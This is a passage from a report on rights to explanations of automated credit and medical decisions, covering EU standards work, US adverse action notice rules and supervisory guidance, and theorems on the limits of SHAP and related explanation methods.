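| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | To understand the assessment and seek a review | 20 November 2026 |

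None of these provisions names a method such as SHAP or LIME, or sets a metric or a pass mark. They resemble performance-based clauses, but most state the required result too vaguely for an inspector to measure.

### The charge of regulatory fiction

Górski thinks technical explanations cannot fulfil these rights. They suit developers looking for bugs, but they give consumers weights and formulas they cannot use. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm complies on paper and the consumer is no better off. In earlier work that Górski cites, lawyers were shown passages in which LIME or SHAP had marked words as important, and they were unsure how to interpret them.

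Górski bases his remedy on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. We expect a judge to state the facts and the law and to show how her decision follows from them, not to report which neurons fired while she was deciding. Górski wants a lender to add the same kind of justification to any technical explanation.

The charge of empty compliance fits some past practice. Górski reports that a Dutch appeal court and an Austrian court were satisfied with the general weights of the factors, which tell an applicant little about her own case. The charge fits the law less well since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which Górski does not discuss. The Court of Justice of the European Union stated in its press release on the judgment that the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge" the decision. A lender that sends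 a consumer only a list of SHAP values fails that test and so has not complied. Firms may still escape penalties if few consumers complain and authorities rarely check, but that is a weakness in enforcement.

The proposed remedy would help applicants challenge decisions. A faithful explanation might show that postcode counted against an applicant, but a lender required to justify the decision would have to say why postcode is relevant to whether she will repay. She could then dispute that reason as well as the fact that postcode counted against her.

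But a justification without a faithful explanation would be a worse fiction. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, and acknowledges that they can present false information as fact. Even if every statement in a justification were true, it might not reflect how the model reached its decision. A consumer can see that a list of SHAP values is incomprehensible, but a well-argued letter would give her no reason for suspicion. The Court's demand for the procedure "actually applied" rules out an unfaithful letter in principle, but enforcing it requires somebody to detect that the letter is unfaithful.

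### How a standard gains legal weight

The laws state purposes without giving the technical detail. For high-risk systems, much of that detail will come from harmonised standards. The first of these to be completed for the AI Act is EN 18286, which covers quality management.

The standards work began with a request from the European Commission in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a bill. The Commission amended the request in January 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission lists ten areas it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and quality management.

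JTC 21, a joint committee that the two bodies set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, civil society and universities join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings and can point out problems, but do not write the text.

When a draft is ready, it goes out for public enquiry. The national bodies comment on it, and 17 partner and liaison organisations can comment too, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies. The draft of EN 18286 appeared on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's commentary, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. CEN-CENELEC announced the finished standard in July 2026 in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

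A published standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Before citing it, the Commission checks the text against the Act, using an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the legal effect of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, following Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

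The process took almost three and a half years. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, reached the public in 2024, more than a year after the Commission's original request. A standard on explanations that took as long could easily be out of date for the newest models when it gained legal force.

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises and documents its work under Article 17 of the Act. It does not cover what an explanation should contain, but it could still make explanation methods harder to replace. A provider with a quality management system writes down its procedures, trains staff to follow them and controls changes to them. If one of those procedures is to compute SHAP values for every output, dropping SHAP means revising the procedure, retraining the staff and recording why.

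A provider may prove compliance without following a harmonised standard, but this takes more work. Annex IV requires it to describe its own solutions in detail instead of just listing the cited standards it followed. The difference is larger for products under certain EU laws that let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use this option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications adopted by the Commission, for all the high-risk requirements, including transparency and human oversight. A manufacturer might therefore have to pay for an outside assessment to use a better explanation method than the standard allows.

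The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which bind providers. None of the ten areas in the request covers Article 86, and the presumption does not extend to the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. A lender therefore cannot rely on a harmonised AI standard for a legal presumption that its letter to a refused applicant is adequate.

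But the standard could affect that letter indirectly. The software firm will design its scoring model to meet the transparency standard, and the lender will probably base its letters on whatever explanations the software produces. If the standard favours feature attribution, applicants will tend to receive feature attributions reworded as sentences.

### The transparency and oversight drafts

The detail on explanations will come from prEN 18229, a draft standard in several parts called the AI trustworthiness framework. Part 2 covers accuracy and robustness according to the bibliography of EN 18286, but transparency according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts.

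The likely reason is that JTC 21 renumbered the parts. It originally planned for Part 1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 to cover accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists human oversight as a separate Part 3, so JTC 21 has since split up Part 1. StandICT.eu's title for Part 2 fits the new arrangement, and the scope listed with it covers only transparency. Transparency therefore now belongs to Part 2, and the title in the bibliography is probably left over from the old plan.

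According to StandICT.eu, Part 2 will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector. The requirements set it apart from TS 6254. If the Commission cites Part 2, firms that follow its "shall" clauses will be presumed to conform with the parts of Article 13 it covers.

Part 3 is still a draft. DIN published the English version in August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October. JTC 21 still has to deal with the comments, and then the Commission will review the draft. Part 3 may matter as much for explanations as Part 2, because Article 14 is where the Act mentions interpretation tools. A clause requiring providers to show overseers the most influential features for each output would write feature attribution into the standard, while one requiring evidence that overseers can tell when the system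 is wrong would leave the method open.

### Which links are in place

In Europe, the strongest part of the case for entrenchment is the legal weight of standards. Standards can confer a presumption of conformity, EN 18286 has shown that one written for the AI Act can do so, and complying by another route costs more. But the laws don't name or favour any explanation method or metric, and whether a standard will do so depends on the final wording of prEN 18229. The Court's remark about varying the personal data comes closest so far, but it is only a suggestion.

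It is too early to say whether firms will build on a favoured method. Providers of Annex III systems have until December 2027 to comply, and many will need to start before the standards are final. They may design their systems around the drafts, so a method in a draft could spread even if JTC 21 later removed it. No AI Act standard has been in force long enough to show what happens when new evidence casts doubt on a method.

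The GDPR provides a check on flawed standards. Suppose the transparency standard favoured a method that researchers later found gave inaccurate explanations of what drives language models. A provider that used it would keep the presumption of conformity under the AI Act until the Commission restricted or withdrew the standard's citation. But a lender that passed the resulting explanation on to a consumer would have no such protection under the GDPR, and the consumer could argue that the explanation did not describe the procedure actually applied. To win, she would need evidence about how the model reached its decision in her case, and the provider is likely to hold most of it.

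## Explanation rules in practice in credit, banking and medicine

Europe's rights to an explanation of a credit decision are recent, but US creditors have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They give these reasons in an adverse action notice, which they must also send when they close an account or refuse to raise a credit limit. Banks also answer to supervisors for their models, and makers of medical devices answer to device regulators. All three fields therefore have some record of how firms and regulators behave when firms must account for their models.

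### The duty to state principal reasons

Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve their standing or correct an error.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the decision. A creditor cannot tell an applicant only that her score was too low. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation maintained by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The reasons must be faithful to the decision but need not be plausible, so the creditor must disclose "age of automobile", for example, if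 it was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

The applicant can still learn very little from the notice. The creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The number of reasons is not fixed, but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

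The official interpretation also describes two ways to choose the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, taken either from applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score or from all applicants. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, trace the text to 1985, when lenders used scorecards that added up points for each factor.

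The two methods can give different main reasons for the same refusal, and either answer complies. Suppose a refused applicant earned 10 points for length of employment and 12 for her use of existing credit. Applicants who only just passed averaged 18 and 25 points on these factors, so she fell short by 8 and 13, and credit use is the main reason under the first method. If all applicants averaged 22 and 15 points, she fell short by 12 and 3, and length of employment is the main reason under the second.

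Neither method works on a model that doesn't score each factor separately. In the small loan table used earlier, low savings reduce a low-income applicant's score by 40 points and a high-income applicant's by 24, so savings has no single point value. Modern credit models contain many such interactions.

A creditor with a model of this kind has to find another method, and the CFPB accepts any that gives results "substantially similar" to either of the two. This is the closest US credit law comes to fixing a method, because newer methods are judged against a scorecard procedure. The Act strengthens the effect by protecting creditors from liability if they act in good faith on an official interpretation. But under the same comment, the regulation requires no single method and allows various ones, so similarity to the old procedures is better read as one safe way to comply than as the only one.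 Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether firms use the two methods at all.

### The Bureau's warning and its withdrawal

The CFPB's view of complex models has changed with the administration. During the first Trump administration, the agency described the "built-in flexibility" of Regulation B as compatible with AI, according to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023). It also shielded one company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data for credit decisions.

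Under the Biden administration, the CFPB issued a stricter circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A creditor cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

In the first footnote, the Bureau said that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, that creditors must be able to validate the approximation, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This was a direct warning about methods such as LIME and SHAP, though the Bureau did not name them, forbid their use or describe what validation would involve. A lender can compare an explanation with a scorecard line by line, but for a neural network it would have to choose one of the disputed proxies for faithfulness.

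A second circular, in 2023, concerned the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusing credit. Under the regulation, creditors already could not just tick the closest reason on the list if it was not the factor they actually used.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave three general reasons: it now wanted guidance only where this was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), counts 67 withdrawn documents and notes that the Bureau did not question the content of any of them.

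In April 2026 the Bureau amended Regulation B itself. The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), reports that the Bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. On 21 July 2026, the Bureau stopped treating lending practices as unlawful under the Act merely because they disproportionately affect a protected group. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes this as the loss of a tool for finding unintended bias.

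Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the 2026 rule kept the notice requirements, including the duty to give reasons, and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The official interpretation still requires the reasons given to be accurate.

The Bureau's only explicit warning about approximate explanations lasted three years and was removed for reasons unrelated to whether such explanations work, while the two scorecard methods from 1985 remain. The circular containing the warning was easy to issue and easy to remove because it ranked low. If a standards body warns firms about a failing method in an annex or a guidance note, that warning might likewise be the least durable part of its text.

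### How one bank proposed to pick the reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, propose a replacement for the scorecard methods. They point out that the important factors are easy to find when a model simply adds up separate contributions, but difficult to find once it has interactions, even if the model is linear. The bank later filed a patent application for their method.

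The procedure first groups related features into factors that a notice can name, such as several measures of credit history. It then chooses a reference profile that the model would approve and swaps the applicant's values into that profile one factor at a time. It attributes each change in the model's output to the factor just swapped, and averages each factor's changes over all possible swap orders, as SHAP does. The factors with the largest averages become the principal reasons.

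This version is called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap. The SHAP calculation shown earlier fills in an unknown feature by averaging over a population, which requires assumptions about how features vary together. B-Shap uses the reference profile's value instead, so the bank only has to run the model on profiles that mix the applicant's values with the reference's. The explanation therefore depends on which reference profile the bank chooses. For the applicant in the loan table, who scored 30 when the pass mark was 55, there are three approved profiles to choose from.

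| Reference profile | Its score | Points lost through income | Points lost through savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high savings | 82 | 20 | 32 |
| Low income, high savings | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| High income, low savings | 58 | 28 | 0 |

In the first row, switching income first lowers the score by 12 points and switching it second lowers it by 28, an average of 20. In the other two rows, the applicant already matches the reference on one factor, so that factor accounts for none of the drop. A lender could name savings, income or both, and the arithmetic would be exact in each case.

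Nair and colleagues considered several kinds of reference and used a strong one in their illustration, with each predictor at a favourable 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. They cite the first example method in the official interpretation, which compares her with people who only just passed. Barocas and colleagues had read that method as a comparison with an average that ignores the decision boundary. Shanklin and colleagues have the better reading, since applicants "at or slightly above" the minimum are close to it.

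Moving the reference closer to the pass mark still does not settle which reference to use. In the loan table, the profile nearest the pass mark scores 58, and comparing the applicant with it attributes the refusal to income alone. A notice based on that profile would not mention savings, even though higher savings would also have got this applicant the loan.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) deals with the problem by averaging over several approved references, but the lender must then choose the references and their weights. The paper states that exact arithmetic does not show that the choice was appropriate. It also notes that if features are grouped and the "revolving credit" group counts most against an applicant, the lender still does not know whether to write that her balance was high, her credit limit was low or she had used too much of it.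 The lender also cannot get a group's Shapley value by adding up the values that standard software reports for each feature, because the sum is generally different.

### When two factors count only together

Shanklin and colleagues found a further problem that remains even when everyone agrees on the reference. Their credit example is easy to follow without their general account of faithfulness tests.

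The model in the example predicts the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that the borrower defaults divided by the chance that she does not. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The applicant has all four problems, but the notice has room for only two.

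| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect of 4 equally between the two factors that cause it. Each gets 2, so the notice names delinquency and inquiries instead. But correcting either unnamed factor would help her more than correcting either named one. If she missed the cut-off by 3.5, clearing only the delinquency or removing only the inquiries would not get her the loan, but paying down her cards would. If the lender's figure for her card use was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

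The B-Shap ranking is also defensible. Its shares add up to 9.5, the gap between the applicant and the reference, while the figures in the last column add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. If a principal reason is a factor that accounts for a large share of the gap, the notice is right.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also mislead. Suppose a model imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement rule. They conclude that a lender using B-Shap has to justify its treatment of joint effects by the purpose of the notice, since Regulation B does not define how large a share makes a reason "principal".

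A notice listing four reasons, as the CFPB's advice allows, would have named all of these factors. But a model with dozens of factors has the same problem, because most of them won't fit in the notice. The problem also grows with the number of factors that act together, because B-Shap would divide a joint effect of ten factors into ten small shares. Complex models appeal to lenders partly because they find such combinations.

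Barocas and colleagues explain why one ranking cannot easily serve both of Congress's aims. An applicant who wants to know what the lender held against her needs the factors that dominated the decision, but to be approved next time she needs to know which changes would work, and these may be quite different. Advice about changes also assumes she can change one thing at a time. If she is told to raise her income and finds a better-paid job, her length of employment goes back to zero and the model may refuse her again. The lender decides which explanation she gets, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it may choose the one that suits it.

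### Tests of commercial tools

Many lenders buy software that produces the reasons for a refusal. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness: Insights from Consumer Lending*, a 2023 study by the US research organisation FinRegLab with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, compared tools from seven companies and open-source methods on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a model's refusals, including in complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best for every regulatory task.

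This suggests that lenders can check an approximation of a complex credit model and that some approximations pass, which is evidence against the strongest form of the CFPB's doubt. It also shows that lenders cannot assume a commercial product works. A lender that bought one of the weaker tools would have sent notices that looked just like other lenders' notices.

Whether an explanation method does well in a test depends on what the testers count as a good reason. Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab assessed reasons by different criteria from those implicit in the Wells Fargo procedure. In the four-factor example, a test that corrects one factor at a time would favour a notice naming credit history and card use, while B-Shap would favour delinquency and inquiries. The study's credit models also predicted default from structured data, so the findings do not carry over to a language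 model that reads an applicant's whole file.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Adverse action notices protect applicants, whereas bank supervisors worry that a bank will lose money or misjudge its risks because it relied on a bad model. For 15 years the main US guidance on model risk was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, which did not favour any explanation method. O'Shaughnessy quotes its advice that "Any single test is rarely sufficient" and that banks should apply a variety of tests, and argues that this suited explanation methods well because a supervisor could weigh several inconclusive results together.

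The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced that letter. The new text mentions explanation only briefly. It says that a bank validating a model should assess whether its design is sound, and that for some models "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the underlying theory. The regulators do not define these measures or set a pass mark for them.

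The new guidance is also weaker than almost any text discussed so far. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly. Banks must decide for themselves what controls such systems need. In April the OCC, one of the three regulators, announced that it plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. Because the guidance does not apply to these capable models, it cannot entrench a failing explanation method for them, but it also does not help banks tell whether a language model's stated reasons are true.

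The exclusion does not affect the notice duty, so a bank that uses a language model to decide on a loan must still give the applicant accurate reasons. Under the official interpretation, the reasons for a scoring system's decision must come from the factors it scored, and the reasons for a human judgement must come from what the person "actually reviewed" in the file. A language model that reads the whole file gives no factor a score, and nobody can observe which parts of the file influenced it.

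The Financial Stability Institute, which the Bank for International Settlements runs to support financial supervisors, published *Managing explanations* in 2025. The paper argues that supervisors mostly require explainability only implicitly, through general rules on model risk, and that complex AI models may be unable to meet those rules. It also notes that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept a model that is harder to explain if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards, but could be stricter where a bank uses AI to calculate the capital it must hold.

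That would remove one cause of entrenchment, since a bank would not have to produce a doubtful explanation to get a good model approved. But it would not help an applicant who needs to know why the model rejected her application, so it suits supervision better than consumer credit.

Canada has chosen broader coverage than the United States. Its financial supervisor's Guideline E-23 includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The supervisor published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline sets principles rather than requiring any particular explanation method, and the supervisor expects institutions to match their controls to the risk of each model.

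The US changes show that a supervisor can replace old guidance, though not quickly. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models among the texts that regulators rescinded. The bulletin had been in place for 29 years, during which lenders moved from scorecards to machine learning.

### Explanations in medical devices

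Medical AI often comes with a visible explanation, such as a heatmap colouring the parts of a scan that influenced a diagnosis. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess these features. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the framework is a research proposal and does not bind manufacturers.

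It scores an explanation on four criteria. Consistency is whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly. Plausibility is whether it matches what an expert would point to. Fidelity is another name for faithfulness, and usefulness is whether the explanation helps a clinician do the task. It keeps plausibility strictly separate from fidelity. If a model tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading the patient information printed at the edge of the image, a heatmap that highlights the edge is implausible but faithful.

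The first three criteria were tested on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a single lesion in a known position. A neural network looked for the lesions, and two methods drew heatmaps to explain its output. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to measure how much each contributes, while Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns in the network's internal activity. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better and scored higher on fidelity. Changing the radiation dose or rotating the image altered the heatmaps noticeably even when the model's accuracy stayed stable.

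One fidelity test scrambled the network's learned parameters. A heatmap that looks the same afterwards cannot have depended on what the network had learned. Another test removed the area the heatmap marked as most important. In one illustration, the heatmap changed but the model's prediction did not. Lago and colleagues took this as a sign of higher fidelity, but it could equally suggest the opposite, because removing an area that drove the prediction should have changed the prediction.

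The order of the tests is a more serious weakness. An explanation must pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before clinicians test its usefulness. A manufacturer that followed this order strictly would discard the heatmap highlighting the patient information because it fails on plausibility, and might never learn that the model was using the wrong part of the image. The framework sets no pass marks and says each application should justify its own. A regulator that later made the framework a requirement would do better to put the fidelity test first and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model.

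Medical device regulators ask for less. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A device can therefore reach the market without an explanation of its outputs if its maker can show it is safe and effective.

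US law gives some software makers a reason to provide explanations. Since 2016, certain software that advises health professionals has fallen outside device regulation if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The review condition is performance-based, but a maker could be tempted to meet it with a fluent rationale that a doctor can read and agree with, even if it has nothing to do with the recommendation.

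### Have the rules kept firms on older methods?

The best evidence for such an effect comes from US consumer credit. O'Shaughnessy drew on interviews and documents to conclude that the notice rules make lenders more cautious about algorithms and may lead them to prefer more interpretable models for important decisions. An officer of one creditor argued that the rules force developers to ask themselves whether they are "comfortable telling the world" that they rely on the variables they select. O'Shaughnessy also found that the rules had created a market for tools designed to satisfy Regulation B.

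These are informed judgements, without figures on how many lenders held back or for how long. There is also contrary evidence. Lenders have adopted machine learning under the same rules, and the Wells Fargo researchers devised a new procedure because the bank wanted reasons for the decisions of models that the scorecard methods could not handle.

Even if a lender did keep a simple model because of the notice duty, that would not be entrenchment, because the lender could read accurate reasons off the model. The evidence from credit, banking and medicine shows no rule that forced a firm to keep an explanation method after learning that it failed on the firm's model. The "substantially similar" clause is the most likely to have that effect, but only if lenders or examiners treated the 1985 methods as compulsory.

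It would be hard to prove that a rule made a lender keep a simple model. The notice duty has applied nationwide for fifty years, so there are no American consumer lenders outside it to compare with. A lender may keep its scorecard because it works well enough, because the staff know it, or because a new model would need months of validation. Lenders that keep simple models also tend to differ in size and customers from those that do not.

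A researcher could get better evidence by studying banks that lend to both consumers and large businesses, since Regulation B's notice rules are looser for large businesses. If a bank used complex models only for business loans, the stricter consumer notice rules might be the cause, but so might the larger size of business loans or the bank's greater knowledge of each borrower. A researcher could also compare lenders' model files from before May 2022, when the CFPB issued a circular expressing doubts about approximate explanations, with those from after May 2025, when it withdrew the circular. But Regulation B required accurate reasons throughout, so if lenders' methods did not change, either the circular had no influence or the regulation was already having the same effect.

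## Theorems on what common explanation methods cannot show

A lender that uses SHAP to pick the reasons for a refusal can test those reasons on its own model, but the applicant has to judge the model from the explanation alone. Researchers have proved that, for large classes of models, explanations from SHAP and several other popular methods do not let her safely conclude anything about the model beyond her own result.

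### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, begin with what the recipient of the explanation already knows, for example that the model is a decision tree. Her score rules out every tree that would have scored her differently, and the explanation rules out every tree that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if it further limits how the model might score other people. More precisely, for a large enough random sample of other applicants, there must be a probability above zero that the explanation rules out some pattern of scores that was possible before it.

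The earlier loan table illustrates this. Suppose the applicant who scored 30 knows that the model distinguishes only two bands of income and two of savings, and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. Her SHAP values were −12 for income and −18 for savings. The difference of 6 equals the expected score of someone known only to have low income minus that of someone known only to have low savings. Each expected score is the average of her own 30 and one score she does not know, so the two unknown scores must differ by 12. She can therefore deduce that a person with low income and high savings scores exactly 12 points more than a person with high income and low savings, which matches the table's scores of 70 and 58.

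A faithful explanation can still be uninformative. If the lender explained her score of 30 by repeating that it was 30, the statement would be true of the model, but she would learn nothing.

### Deep trees and shallow trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to each person, and its depth is the largest number it applies to anyone. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP values are informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, but give her no information about other people if the tree may be arbitrarily deep. The theorem covers exact SHAP values on tabular data whose numerical features can take any combination of values.

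The proof starts from the fact that SHAP reveals the applicant's features one at a time, so her SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the scores of real or imaginary people who share at least one exact value with her. If the lender records income to the penny, hardly anyone in a random sample will have exactly her income. A deep tree can isolate a thin sliver around that income, assign whatever scores produce −12 and −18 there, and score everyone else in any way. A tree of limited depth can't keep doing this as the number of people it has to fit grows. With at most K questions, it has at most 2^K end points, called leaves, and once it has to fit more people than that, it has no leaves left for slivers.

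SHAP fails in the same way on models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, if each contribution can be a decision tree of any depth. This is more surprising, because SHAP recovers the contributions of such a model exactly. The applicant learns exactly what her income of £30,000 contributed, but an income of £30,001 might contribute something quite different.

Günther and colleagues proved parallel results for three other kinds of explanation, including anchors and gradients. An anchor is a rule the applicant satisfies, such as "income below £45,000". It is reported with its precision, which is the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes with each feature, measured at the applicant's exact values.

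| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known depth limit, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even if their slope is limited | Functions whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
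| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and continuous functions, if a closer counterfactual may exist | Trees with a known depth limit, or any of these functions if no closer counterfactual exists |

The closest counterfactual is informative because anyone who differs from the applicant by less than it does gets the same decision as she does. In practice, software searches by trial and error for a nearby counterfactual, with no guarantee that it is the closest.

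For the uninformative cases in the table, any finite number of explanations is still uninformative, because each one constrains the model only on a small part of the input space. For anchors, the proof requires that the rules do not overlap.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. They regard their theorems as proving one version of this for tabular data. If the conjecture is right, post hoc explanations lose much of their appeal, since firms use them to avoid having to choose a simple model. But a model that is simple in this sense may still be hard to read. A decision tree of depth 12 can have 4,096 leaves, far more than a loan applicant would read, though the lender could tell her the depth limit.

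### Earlier impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone can tell from an attribution if the model's score would rise or fall when a feature increases slightly. They treated this as a hypothesis test and measured how often the user gets each answer right in the worst case. For someone who tosses a coin, the two rates add up to 1. They proved that if the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of models is rich enough, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better.

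A method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average. It is linear if, in a model that only adds up separate contributions, each feature gets the value it would have on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

A model that uses only income shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, or 30 − 60 = −30. We can change the model near her income so that the score falls as income rises, while keeping her own score at 30 and adjusting the scores of people further away to keep the average at 60. The attribution is still −30, but she would now be wrong to conclude that earning slightly more would help. The argument requires a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, such as neural networks of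 reasonable size, and a reference population that includes people outside the changed region.

A value of zero is equally unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result, which does not follow in general. Bilodeau and colleagues found that simply running the model many times with changed inputs can answer such questions better than complex attribution methods.

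In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (explainable AI), Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give small functions for which Shapley values rank features in the wrong order. One of these functions has two features, each 0 or 1.

| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 3 | 3 |

When both features are 1, the output is 3, and it stays 3 whatever feature 2 is, as long as feature 1 stays at 1. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. In this case, only feature 1 is relevant.

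The expected output is 2.5 when neither feature is known, 3 when only feature 1 is known, 3.5 when only feature 2 is known, and 3 when both are known. Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.5, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Revealing feature 2 first adds 1, and revealing it second adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Feature 2 therefore gets all the credit, even though feature 1 alone determines the output in this case.

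Earlier work had found the same problem in functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.75% of the functions examined. More extreme failures were much rarer. For example, the single irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than all three relevant ones in just over 1,500 of more than a million cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) then proved that for every even number of features from four up, there is a function in which some relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and some irrelevant feature has a non-zero value.

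The two-feature example has a weakness that the 0-or-1 functions lack. Huang and Marques-Silva treat its outputs as classes, but if 0, 3 and 4 are only names for classes, averaging them makes no sense. If they are scores, averaging them is valid, but SHAP can also be defended, because learning feature 2 does raise the expected output for someone who does not yet know feature 1. The counterexample shows that a reader cannot take even correctly calculated Shapley values as a measure of which features the output depends on in the case at hand.

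*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they move together. If income and savings rise and fall together, a lender's model may rely mostly on income, and an equally good one mostly on savings. A faithful ranking can then change when the lender retrains its model, and it can stay stable only by leaving the two features unranked against each other. A standard that required all three properties would be impossible to meet when features are collinear.

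*Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can give importance to variables with no statistical link to the outcome the model predicts. For example, room temperature may be unrelated to a disease but distort a blood test, so a good model subtracts its effect. An explanation that gives temperature importance misleads a doctor who wants to learn about the disease, but an explanation meant to be faithful to the model should mention temperature, because the model uses it.

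### An error nearby and a correct refusal

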